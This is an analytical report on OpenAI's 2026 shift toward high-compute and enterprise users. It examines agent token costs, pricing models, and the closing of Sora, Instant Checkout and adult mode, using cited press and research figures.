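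Evans also said that spreading software through large companies from the bottom up "almost never works". OpenAI and Anthropic were both recruiting consultants and private equity firms to sell for them, and Tech Newsday reported that OpenAI was discussing a $10 billion joint venture with several such firms. Menlo's figure of 27 per cent for bottom-up spending suggests that Evans overstated the point, but most of the money still came through central purchasing.

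The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson approved of the new focus but thought OpenAI already had a better sales channel in Microsoft, which owned 27 per cent of its for-profit arm. In *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (Olson, 2026; republished in full by Advisor Perspectives), she urged Altman to repair the relationship. Three-quarters of the 500 largest American companies used Microsoft 365, which included the AI assistant Copilot, as their main office software. Olson contrasted Microsoft 365's 450 million users with ChatGPT's 900 million. She called OpenAI's consumers "an enormous computing cost" and thought Microsoft's business customers offered a way to make a profit.

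Her column also contains the best argument against relying on Microsoft. Copilot had begun to use Claude for multi-step tasks and to check answers from OpenAI's model before users saw them, so Microsoft could sell AI to its customers without favouring OpenAI.

Less than a week after the column appeared, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that the partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She called demand through Bedrock, the service that offers AI models to Amazon's cloud customers, "frankly staggering", according to *OpenAI says Microsoft limited its reach*. Dresser had a new deal with Amazon to promote, so her enthusiasm for Bedrock is weak evidence of how much it would sell. But her complaint about Microsoft suggests that OpenAI had already tried the sales channel Olson recommended and found it too narrow.

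## What is a high-compute user, and how would 900 million of them pay?

Simo did not define "high-compute user" in any of her published remarks. The closest thing to a definition is in a study OpenAI published two months earlier, which ranked ChatGPT subscribers by how much reasoning the models did for them. People can move up that ranking by asking more or harder questions. Handing a whole task to an agent uses far more compute than either, because of how language models process text.

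### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model has no memory of its own between steps, so each time it has to write something, the software around it sends the whole conversation again. This takes little compute in a short chat. If someone asks how to word a polite refusal, the model processes a few hundred tokens and writes a few hundred more.

An agent such as Codex goes through this at every step of a job. The software adds each file the agent opens and each error message it gets to the conversation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the twentieth. Over all 20 steps it processes 420,000, although the conversation never holds more than 40,000. Over 40 steps the total is 1.64 million, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number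 of tokens processed.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by giving eight models 500 real software bugs to fix, four times each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several exchanges. Most of the extra tokens were input, which the model reads, rather than output, which it writes.

AI companies reduce the cost by caching. They store the work a model has already done on the earlier part of a conversation and charge much less to reuse it. But when Bai and colleagues looked closely at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was still the largest cost at every stage of the job because there was so much of it.

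Office tasks work the same way, with spreadsheets and PDFs in place of program files. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of how to train office agents, describes a task in which the agent reads a demand forecast and four companies' quotations for shipping cartons, works out three years of costs, builds a workbook and recommends one supplier. On thousands of professional tasks of this kind, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 took an average of 61 turns and produced about 48,000 reasoning tokens, the tokens a model writes while working toward an answer.

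Simple clerical jobs need far less compute. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to code invoices, process refunds and do a dozen similar jobs. In a typical run at the low reasoning setting, the model read about 23,000 tokens and wrote 539 over 17 turns.

High compute use is a poor guide to how much useful work someone gets done. When Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same agent on the same fault, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the gap was thirtyfold. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing the task more carefully can substantially cut the tokens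 used for some coding jobs, so a high-compute user may just be someone who gives vague instructions.

OpenAI is also trying to reduce compute per user. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. Compute per user will therefore rise only if the amount of work people give the models grows faster than the models' efficiency.

### What one task costs

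In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents that have to act while a clock is running, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 224,842 input tokens and 6,117 output tokens per task. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for developers in late 2026, gives $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for that model. At those prices, the average task costs 51 cents, with 45 cents for input and 6 cents for output.

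That calculation leaves out caching, and GPT-6.1 Sol's cached input costs 10 cents per million tokens. *WorkFactory* assumes in its cost estimates that 99.2 per cent of an agent's input comes from the cache. With that much caching, the 51-cent task costs about 9 cents, excluding OpenAI's charge for writing to the cache. The table compares both figures with one of Xu and Wu's clerical jobs and with a short chat, assumed to use about 500 tokens of input and 300 of output.

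| Job, at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Number that $20 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat (assumed) | 500 | 300 | $0.004 | 5,000 |
| Clerical job | 23,110 | 539 | $0.05 | About 390 |
| Agent's task, 99.2% of input cached | 224,842 | 6,117 | $0.09 | About 230 |
| Agent's task, nothing cached | 224,842 | 6,117 | $0.51 | 39 |

A Plus subscriber would have to start more than 160 short chats a day to use up the $20 monthly fee. Without caching, two agent tasks a day would be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, costs four times as much per token. If it used the same number of tokens, the tenth uncached task of the month would take the subscriber past $20.

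These figures are prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less than this to run a task. They are what OpenAI could have earned by selling the same tokens to a developer. One agent task is priced the same as 20 to 130 short chats, and that ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### OpenAI's seven-times finding

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) tried to measure how deeply people use ChatGPT. "Capability overhang" is the company's term for the gap between what AI can do and what typical users do with it. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens ChatGPT produced for each person and called the result "thinking capabilities", on the theory that harder questions make the model reason for longer.

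OpenAI then compared the typical user, at the median for reasoning use, with the power user, at the 95th percentile. The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message. Power users therefore seem to send a little more than twice as many messages, and harder questions seem to account for the rest of the gap. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the typical user's total, not counting their work in Codex.

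The comparison covered only Plus subscribers. OpenAI chose them because they paid the same price and had the same automatic access to reasoning models, which makes the comparison fair. But it leaves out free users, who make up more than nine in ten of the people Simo wanted to convert, and Pro subscribers, who are probably the heaviest users. OpenAI acknowledged that Plus subscribers may be keener than average and that the true gap is probably wider than sevenfold.

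OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, turned the finding into a claim about compute. It said power users use seven times more thinking power "and thus 7x more compute power". This doesn't follow, at least for agents, because reasoning tokens can be a tiny part of what the model processes. When Xu and Wu raised GPT-5.6 Sol from low to maximum effort, its reasoning tokens rose 4.5-fold, from 103 to about 465 per job, but total tokens rose by only 23 per cent. Reasoning tokens can also understate the increase in compute. Someone who starts giving ChatGPT long documents and many-step tasks could use a hundred times more compute without the reasoning count rising nearly as much.

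### If everyone used seven times as much

OpenAI's finding still allows a rough estimate of how much more reasoning compute Simo's request would take. Suppose 5 per cent of users need seven units of reasoning and the rest, the typical users, need one. The average is then 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.3 units. Bringing everybody up to seven would take 7 ÷ 1.3, or about 5.4, times as much compute.

The estimate assumes that the number of users stays the same, that the cost of producing a reasoning token has not fallen, and that nobody in the top 5 per cent uses more than seven units. The last assumption is certainly wrong, since seven units is the minimum for that group. If its members averaged 15 units, the increase would be about fourfold.

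A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all 900 million people as if they were Plus subscribers. If 6 per cent of them average 1.3 units and the rest, on free accounts with tighter limits, average a quarter of a unit, the overall average is about 0.31, and raising everyone to seven would take 22 times the compute. OpenAI has not published the free-user figure needed to calculate the exact multiple, but 5.4 is probably too low.

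Even a 5.4-fold rise would be hard to supply. Without efficiency gains, the 3 gigawatts in the Nvidia agreement would be enough only if ChatGPT's reasoning had been using less than about 0.7 of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025. In a more plausible partial success, a quarter of users would reach seven units while the others stayed at one, and OpenAI would need a little less than twice as much compute.

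### Why OpenAI wanted heavier use

At the start of 2026, Simo published *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, which set out the argument behind her March speech. She wrote that models could do far more than most people asked of them, and that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into useful products. ChatGPT was to become a "personal super-assistant" that remembers a person's goals, connects to other services and gets things done without waiting for a question. Codex would become a teammate that takes on whole pieces of a programmer's work.

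The essay has no figures for compute or revenue, and it presents the gap as something OpenAI should close for its users' sake. But in March Simo described much the same plan to her staff as a way to make people use more compute. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had recently made a similar argument. Both companies sell AI by the seat and by the token, so they have an interest in believing that customers use too little of it.

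Friar (2026) argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that more compute leads to better models, which attract more use, and that the revenue from this use pays for more compute. She wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster in the previous three years with more chips. Her figures imply that annualised revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt throughout that period.

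That steady ratio is a problem for Simo's plan, because if OpenAI needs five times the compute for the same 900 million people, it also needs about five times the revenue from them to keep the ratio where it was. Growth from 2023 to 2025 came largely from adding users, and each new subscriber brought in another $20, but an existing subscriber who starts using agents pays nothing extra unless OpenAI changes what it charges. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans objected to Friar's diagram of the cycle on similar grounds, arguing that if every dollar of revenue needs a matching increase in infrastructure, the company has no flywheel, because growth never gets easier.

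OpenAI was planning to buy less compute than it had said it would. It had spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in commitments, but in February it was telling investors that it would spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to a source quoted by Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The real cut may be smaller than it looks, since some reports spread the $1.4 trillion over the period to 2033. Even $600 billion works out at $120 billion a year for five years, which is enormous for a company that took in $13.1 billion and burned through $8 billion in 2025, according to CNBC's sources, quoted by Futurism. At the end of April OpenAI still planned to spend up to $600 billion, and people were asking whether its revenue could keep up, wrote Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

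Within about a month, OpenAI lowered its compute target and Simo told staff to make every user need more compute. The two decisions are compatible if each gigawatt earns more. Evans reports that the $1.4 trillion was to pay for 30 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, $600 billion would buy about 13. OpenAI forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, which would be around $22 billion per gigawatt, twice the ratio in Friar's figures. The calculation is crude because chips improve and OpenAI rents much of its capacity rather than building it. But it suggests that the plan depended on earning more from the same electricity, through models that cost less to run or customers who pay more.

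### How many users pay

According to OpenAI's February figures, subscribers made up about 5.6 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 6.6 per cent with business users included. In June, the Financial Times put the paying share at about 4 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI is reinventing ChatGPT to justify its $1 trillion IPO*, which does not explain how the Financial Times arrived at that number. Four per cent of 900 million is 36 million people, 14 million fewer than OpenAI's count of subscribers.

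The most likely explanation for the Financial Times's 4 per cent is an out-of-date subscriber count. *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), a blog post by mr-branding, cites an earlier report by The Information that ChatGPT had about 35 million subscribers in July 2025, which is 3.9 per cent of 900 million. If the Financial Times divided that count by the newer number of users, it would have got about 4 per cent. Free subscriptions might also account for some of the difference. The Miami Herald mentions deals in which OpenAI gave ChatGPT away to entire countries, and people covered by these deals could count as subscribers without paying anything. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and OpenAI's February figures are the better basis for a calculation.

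Growth Talent reports that OpenAI expected roughly half of its forecast $280 billion in 2030 revenue to come from consumers. If that is right, each of the 900 million weekly users would have to bring in about $13 a month, whether they subscribed or not. If only the 50 million subscribers paid, each would have to pay about $233 a month, more than the price of the Pro plan. More users would lower these averages, but OpenAI still needed a way to earn money from people who had so far paid nothing.

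### Three ways to charge for heavier use

OpenAI can charge a flat subscription, bill for each token or show advertisements. Heavier use affects its profit differently under each.

| Way to charge | What heavier use adds to revenue | When it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Nothing, unless the customer stays longer or moves to a dearer plan | The month's tasks cost more to run than the fee |
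| Metered use | An amount in proportion to the tokens | The price per token is below the cost of producing it |
| Advertising | Something for each additional ad, however much compute the task takes | A task costs more than its ads bring in |

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the podcast BG2Pod that OpenAI introduced subscriptions because the free service kept running out of capacity. He described them as "a way of gracefully turning users away". A flat fee works when most people use little. Bai and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for agents, which can use a large and unpredictable number of tokens even on a simple task.

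Suppose OpenAI's costs match its list prices, and a Plus subscriber goes from 10 agent tasks a month to 70. Without caching, the monthly cost rises from about $5 to $36, turning OpenAI's $15 surplus into a $16 loss. With nearly everything cached, the cost rises only from 87 cents to $6.10, and the subscriber is still profitable.

OpenAI can still make more money from heavier use if it keeps people from cancelling. A subscriber who costs $2 a month to serve and leaves after five months contributes $90, while one who costs $10 a month and stays for a year contributes $120. This is probably the best argument for turning Plus subscribers into high-compute users, particularly since OpenAI had trouble keeping them. OpenAI also caps its losses by limiting how much subscribers can use in any five hours and in any week. But subscribers who keep reaching those limits are the kind of users Simo wanted,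 and they have to stop working or pay for a higher plan.

Metering removes this conflict for OpenAI and passes the risk to the customer. OpenAI now offers some large companies ChatGPT Enterprise contracts that charge by the token for chat, Codex and other agents. A harder task costs the customer more because the model uses more tokens, each at the same price. As long as that price is above OpenAI's cost, OpenAI makes money on every additional task.

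With metering, customers can't tell in advance what they will pay. Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use before starting a job, and every model tended to guess too low. A company also pays for tasks that fail. After a few surprising bills, it may set a budget or send its simpler work to a cheaper model. Falling prices can also reduce OpenAI's revenue. GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did in late 2026, so a customer who switches to the newer model has to use twice as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.

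Neither method works for people who won't pay, who are the great majority. OpenAI can earn money from them through advertising, but that revenue depends on the number of ads shown rather than the work done. At the prices in the first table, a thousand short chats cost $4, so ads would cover them if they brought in more than that. A thousand agent tasks cost $87 with caching and $511 without. Long tasks also offer fewer chances to show an ad, because the user asks once and leaves until the agent has finished.

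Advertising therefore suits the casual chat that Simo wanted ChatGPT to grow beyond. She also wrote in her essay that ChatGPT need not be "the app people spend the most time on", which is usually what an advertising business wants its product to be. Friar argued that ads are worth most when people are close to deciding what to buy or where to go. An agent that plans a holiday or compares washing machines might bring in enough from a single recommendation to pay for its work. That would only partly solve the problem, because few advertisers would pay as much to appear beside a budget spreadsheet.

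Cheaper models are a better solution. On OpenAI's price list for Enterprise customers, the small model GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents per million input tokens, 1 cent when cached, and 50 cents per million output tokens. If Luna could do the same task with the same number of tokens and nearly all the input cached, a thousand tasks would cost about $5.50, hardly more than a thousand chats on GPT-6.1 Sol. A small model may well need more attempts or fail altogether. Still, if their tokens were cheap, free users could plausibly become high-compute users in the sense of using many tokens.

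### Is the capability gap just weak demand?

The term "capability gap" seemed to Evans "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI has not found a product that large numbers of people need. He pointed out that only 5 per cent of users pay and that 80 per cent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of less than three a day. He argued that a more powerful model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week.

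Evans's figures are somewhat weaker than they look, though the typical user does ask for very little. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during 2025, and someone who joined in October had only three months to send 1,000 messages. Evans also writes that 80 per cent use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but the statistic doesn't show that, because 1,000 messages a year is 19 a week.

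OpenAI's seven-times finding is its obvious reply to Evans, but it doesn't answer him, because the heavy users may simply have different jobs. A programmer has work for an agent every day, while a retired teacher may not. The finding does suggest that ChatGPT is useful to some people, since they get far more out of it than others who pay the same $20 for the same tools. In a survey of 9,000 workers that OpenAI cites, those who used the more advanced features also reported saving more time. OpenAI's own employees use it at 15 times the typical level, but that is little guide to what the public would do. OpenAI's figures for business customers slightly support Evans. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 14 per cent had never tried its reasoning and 19 per cent had never used data analysis, although their employers had already paid for both.

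The best reply is that people use much more AI when it comes in a different form. The number of weekly Codex users more than tripled in the first two months of 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Agents were spreading over the same period. Evans himself allows that the chatbot may be the wrong product for what people need, however good the model is, and Simo's plan to turn ChatGPT into a productivity tool starts from a similar suspicion.

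They differ on who will benefit. Evans expects new uses of AI to come from the whole technology industry, and sees no reason why OpenAI should be the company to invent them. Usage of Codex and OpenRouter is also limited evidence, because both attract developers, who already had plenty of work to hand over. Whether the other 900 million users have such work depends on their lives as much as on ChatGPT, and finding out would require evidence of what they do with an agent once they have one.

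## Which projects did OpenAI stop, and which did it keep?

Within about two weeks of Simo's speech, OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, and shelved a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT. It had started to withdraw from in-app shopping before she spoke. OpenAI kept advertising, ChatGPT Health and the hardware project, and it bought a talk show on 2 April.

| Project | Before Simo's speech | What OpenAI did next | Latest reported status |
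|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | App launched in September 2025 | Announced its closure on 24 March | App closed on 26 April; talks in October about passing the model to a startup |
| Instant Checkout | Press reported a retreat on 4 March | Confirmed on 24 March that it would concentrate on product search | Retailers take payment through their own apps |
| Adult mode | Announced in October 2025, delayed twice | Shelved it, according to a report of 25 March | On hold indefinitely |
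| Atlas browser | Launched in October 2025 | Planned to merge it into the superapp | Part of the superapp plan |
| ChatGPT Health | Announced in January 2026 | Kept it | Active in April |
| Jony Ive's device | In development since 2025 | Kept it | Not on sale before February 2027 |
| Advertising | Trial began on 9 February | Kept it | Trial still running in late March |

### Sora's six months as an app

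OpenAI first released Sora to the public in December 2024, but it became widely popular only after OpenAI launched an app alongside a new model on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the model as more realistic and easier to control than earlier ones, and able to produce matching speech and sound effects. Users typed a description and got a ten-second video a few minutes later. They could also upload their own faces to appear in the clips, which other people watched in a feed like TikTok's.

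Sora reached first place in Apple's App Store while it was still invitation-only, and it passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45 per cent, according to Axios. Jin and Toonkel's (2026) investigation for the Wall Street Journal, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that Sora's users peaked at about a million worldwide and then fell to fewer than 500,000. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users by late February, though the two counts may cover different periods.

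Some employees had disliked the Sora app from the start. Some thought a social network built to hold people's attention would damage OpenAI's reputation, and others worried about what users would do with realistic fake videos. Researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team had, and Sora's share surprised some of them because video brought in little money and did nothing to improve the language models.

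### What the videos cost

Jin and Toonkel cite a person familiar with the matter who said Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) reports a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making users' videos, and quotes an executive who called the situation "completely unsustainable".

According to Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), the Forbes estimate assumes that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost about $1.30. At that price, $15 million a day would pay for 11.5 million clips, or more than eleven for each of the app's million users at its peak. That seems too many, even if API customers made some of them. The Journal's figure of $1 million a day is easier to believe for the months after the launch, since it would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users.

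One clip therefore cost about as much as 3 to 15 agent tasks at GPT-6.1 Sol's late-2026 prices. Simo wanted high-compute users, and Sora already had them. But they used Sora to put themselves in film scenes, and OpenAI earned very little from them.

A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 5 per cent of the $8 billion OpenAI burned through in 2025. Making the clips did not take a large share of OpenAI's chips either. Making 770,000 a day would keep about 21,000 chips busy around the clock. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they would use about 32 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025.

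Video in ChatGPT would have been far more expensive. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had made one clip a day, OpenAI would have spent almost $12 million a day, or more than $4 billion a year. It would also have had to train a new model first. These costs probably explain why OpenAI abandoned video altogether instead of closing only the app, whose audience was already shrinking.

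### From "really nailing creation" to closure

About seven weeks before OpenAI closed Sora, Simo said on the podcast ACCESS that it was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its videos would come to ChatGPT, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026). On 17 March, The Decoder repeated a report that OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT.

On 24 March Altman told staff that OpenAI would close every product that used its video models and would not offer video in ChatGPT, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). Jin and Toonkel report that the Sora team was about to start training the model for ChatGPT when managers worked out the cost and cancelled it.

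OpenAI seems to have made its final decision to close Sora late in the process. It gave developers longer and sharper videos on 12 March, in the same week as Simo's speech, and added an editing tool to the app on 19 March, according to TechInformed. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this work if it had already decided to close Sora, unless it kept the decision from the people doing it. Altman and Chen were choosing what to cut during these weeks, so Sora is the clearest case of a project that ended because of the change Simo announced.

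OpenAI needed chips immediately for a model code-named Spud, which was a few weeks from completion and was to run its coding and business products. OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processing resources to Spud before it announced the closure, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI was giving compute to whatever produced "the most long-term economic value".

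Sora also trailed its competitors. Its best version ranked 19th on a leaderboard of video models, behind products from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, according to the same article in The Batch. Sacra points out that several rivals owned large video platforms, such as TikTok and YouTube, which gave them material to train on and an audience. OpenAI had to make deals for training material and build an audience from nothing.

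OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website and 24 September for the API. Customers with unspent Sora credits could use them for Codex. The research team stayed at OpenAI to work on simulating the physical world, which the company hopes will help it build robots.

In October The Information reported that OpenAI might revive Sora through another company. According to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, OpenAI was negotiating with a startup founded by former Sora head Bill Peebles, Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and former Dropbox chief financial officer Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt the model for filmmakers and give OpenAI shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI could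 profit from Sora if the startup succeeded, presumably without supplying all the chips.

### What Disney lost

Disney, Sora's most important partner, agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora's videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It also promised to show a selection of the videos on its streaming service. The agreement involved stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, rather than a cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Heath calls the deal a handshake agreement, and no money had changed hands when OpenAI ended it.

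Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, Jin and Toonkel report. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* says that teams from both companies met on the Monday about a joint project and that Disney's team heard the news half an hour afterwards. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney* (Weprin, 2026) reports that Altman later said he had warned Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, and his predecessor, Bob Iger. These accounts differ on the timing, but Altman could easily have told D'Amaro and Iger before most Disney staff knew.

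Disney was also about to become a business customer for Sora. OpenAI had begun testing a version that would let selected Disney executives design marketing campaigns and special effects, and Disney expected to introduce it in the spring. The companies had also discussed using ChatGPT throughout Disney. By closing Sora, OpenAI gave up a tool for a large company's office work and put a large ChatGPT contract at risk, even though it was supposedly shifting its focus to business. The most likely reason is that coding and office agents promised more revenue per chip.

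Jin and Toonkel describe OpenAI's relationship with Disney as "effectively dormant" and report that Disney was discussing AI tools with more than a dozen other partners. Altman said a few days later that talks with Disney were continuing. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and talks are worth much less than the agreement OpenAI had just abandoned.

### Shopping was already in retreat

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. It let people buy goods from Etsy, Walmart and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT, while the sellers handled delivery, returns and customer support, as Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) explains. On 4 March, between five and eleven days before Simo's meeting, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling the feature back, so her speech can't have caused the decision. She may still have influenced it, because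 The Information later reported that she had been sceptical of the feature.

Few sellers had taken part. Shopify's president told investors on 3 March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* reports that OpenAI had not set up a way to collect state sales taxes. In late March, OpenAI blamed weak user engagement and too little flexibility for merchants, according to Çıtak's *Why OpenAI pivots ChatGPT away from e-commerce* (2026).

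OpenAI kept shopping in ChatGPT, which still finds and compares products, and retailers can build their own apps inside it to take the payment. This is less work for OpenAI and keeps the part of shopping most useful for advertising. Axios counted the new shopping policy, announced on the same day as Sora's closure, as part of a retreat from consumer products. That description fits the announcement, but the retreat had begun three weeks earlier because the checkout was doing badly.

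### Adult mode and legal risk

The Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved adult mode, which only verified adults could have used, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Built In says Simo called Sora and adult mode side quests, but her quoted remarks name neither.

Safety concerns explain this decision better than her speech does. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed adult mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age-checking system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI said it wanted to study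 the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

Investors were worried too. Elon Musk's xAI had faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions after people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in images, including minors. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over users' suicides. Sexual conversation in text takes no more compute than any other chat, so OpenAI could free few chips by dropping it.

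Axios made a similar argument about Sora. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. was among those that complained. Axios wrote that OpenAI removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" by closing Sora before an IPO. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main legal risks to investors, so a product with many potential lawsuits and little revenue is an obvious one to drop.

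Relief from copyright disputes was probably a welcome side effect of closing Sora rather than the reason for it. In *Slopped Out*, Tangermann takes the Journal's investigation to mean that OpenAI closed Sora to free up chips for Spud, not because of copyright claims or costs. The timing supports this reading, since OpenAI had kept Sora running through the previous autumn's complaints, and the Disney licence would have made some of its most popular characters legal to use.

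Closing the app also does nothing about videos already in circulation. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) appears on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website under a headline about critics who say the people harmed still have no redress. Axios added that agents bring their own legal risks, since courts have not yet decided who is responsible when an agent acts on a user's behalf.

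### What survived

Built In still listed ChatGPT Health as active on 13 April, which suggests that OpenAI was not avoiding every product that might lead to a lawsuit. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and fitness-app data so that ChatGPT can answer questions about their health. Built In's list also included a jobs website, planned for mid-2026, and a robotics programme in which about 100 people were teaching a mechanical arm to fold laundry and put bread in a toaster. The list leaves out Pulse, the assistant that Altman had postponed in December, and it is unclear whether OpenAI resumed work on it.

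Hardware was the largest exception. Built In cites a report that about 200 engineers were working on a smart speaker, glasses and a lamp with Jony Ive. According to court filings reported by Axios, the first device won't ship before February 2027. OpenAI has kept spending on the project. In September 2026 it reportedly paid more than $300 million for Glass Imaging, a startup that uses AI to improve photographs (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Buys Camera Startup Glass Imaging*).

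Before it goes on sale, a speaker needs mostly engineers and money, which OpenAI could get more easily than chips. The project also belonged to Altman's half of the company. OpenAI kept advertising because free users brought in little revenue without it.

### Why buy a talk show?

On 2 April, about three weeks after Simo warned staff about distractions, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. Simo had led the deal herself. The Information called the purchase one of the most unusual detours in OpenAI's history and reported that some employees thought it was a late April Fools' joke.

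In a memo to staff, published as *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026) praised the TBPN team's editorial instincts and understanding of its audience. "The standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us," she wrote (quoted in IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Buys TBPN*). She argued that a company trying to build AGI had a responsibility to make room for a constructive conversation about the changes AI brings. She also wanted the hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, to advise OpenAI on its communications and marketing. The Information linked this advisory role to a series of public relations mistakes in the preceding months.

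This explains why she wanted the show, but not why it didn't count as a side quest. She could have said that a talk show needs almost no chips and takes no engineers away from Codex. By that standard, TBPN was much easier to justify than Sora. But it still required managers' attention, and Simo had warned staff about distraction.

Other critics doubted that the show could remain independent. Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests, and Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But TBPN's staff now report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that an outlet cannot be independent if it answers to a company's communications department, and that OpenAI could have sponsored the show instead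 of buying it.

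## How was ChatGPT rebuilt for work, and who got the new tools?

OpenAI spent much of 2026 building into ChatGPT an agent that works in people's own files and programs. It released the agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July, in the same desktop application as Codex. On 29 September it added Dots, assistants that keep working when ChatGPT is closed. By December anyone could use Work on a computer, within limits, but only paying customers could have a Dot. The cheapest personal plan with one cost $20 a month.

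### From the superapp memo to ChatGPT Work

The "superapp" in Simo's March memo was to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in a single desktop application. The Decoder noted that Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork that way.

OpenAI had already made one failed attempt, an "agent mode" launched in 2025 that could operate a web browser. Most of its users reportedly gave it up because they didn't know what it was for. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) adds that in the site's earlier tests of agent mode in Atlas, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. A single application could help with the confusion, since people would find the agent in a program they already used, but keeping tasks running longer required a better agent.

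OpenAI took that agent from Codex. Business customers got it first, on 22 April, when OpenAI announced Codex-powered agents that a team could set up once and share (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*). In early June, the Financial Times reported that a redesign of ChatGPT's website and phone app was weeks away and would add coding tools and apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com (Goria, 2026, *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*).

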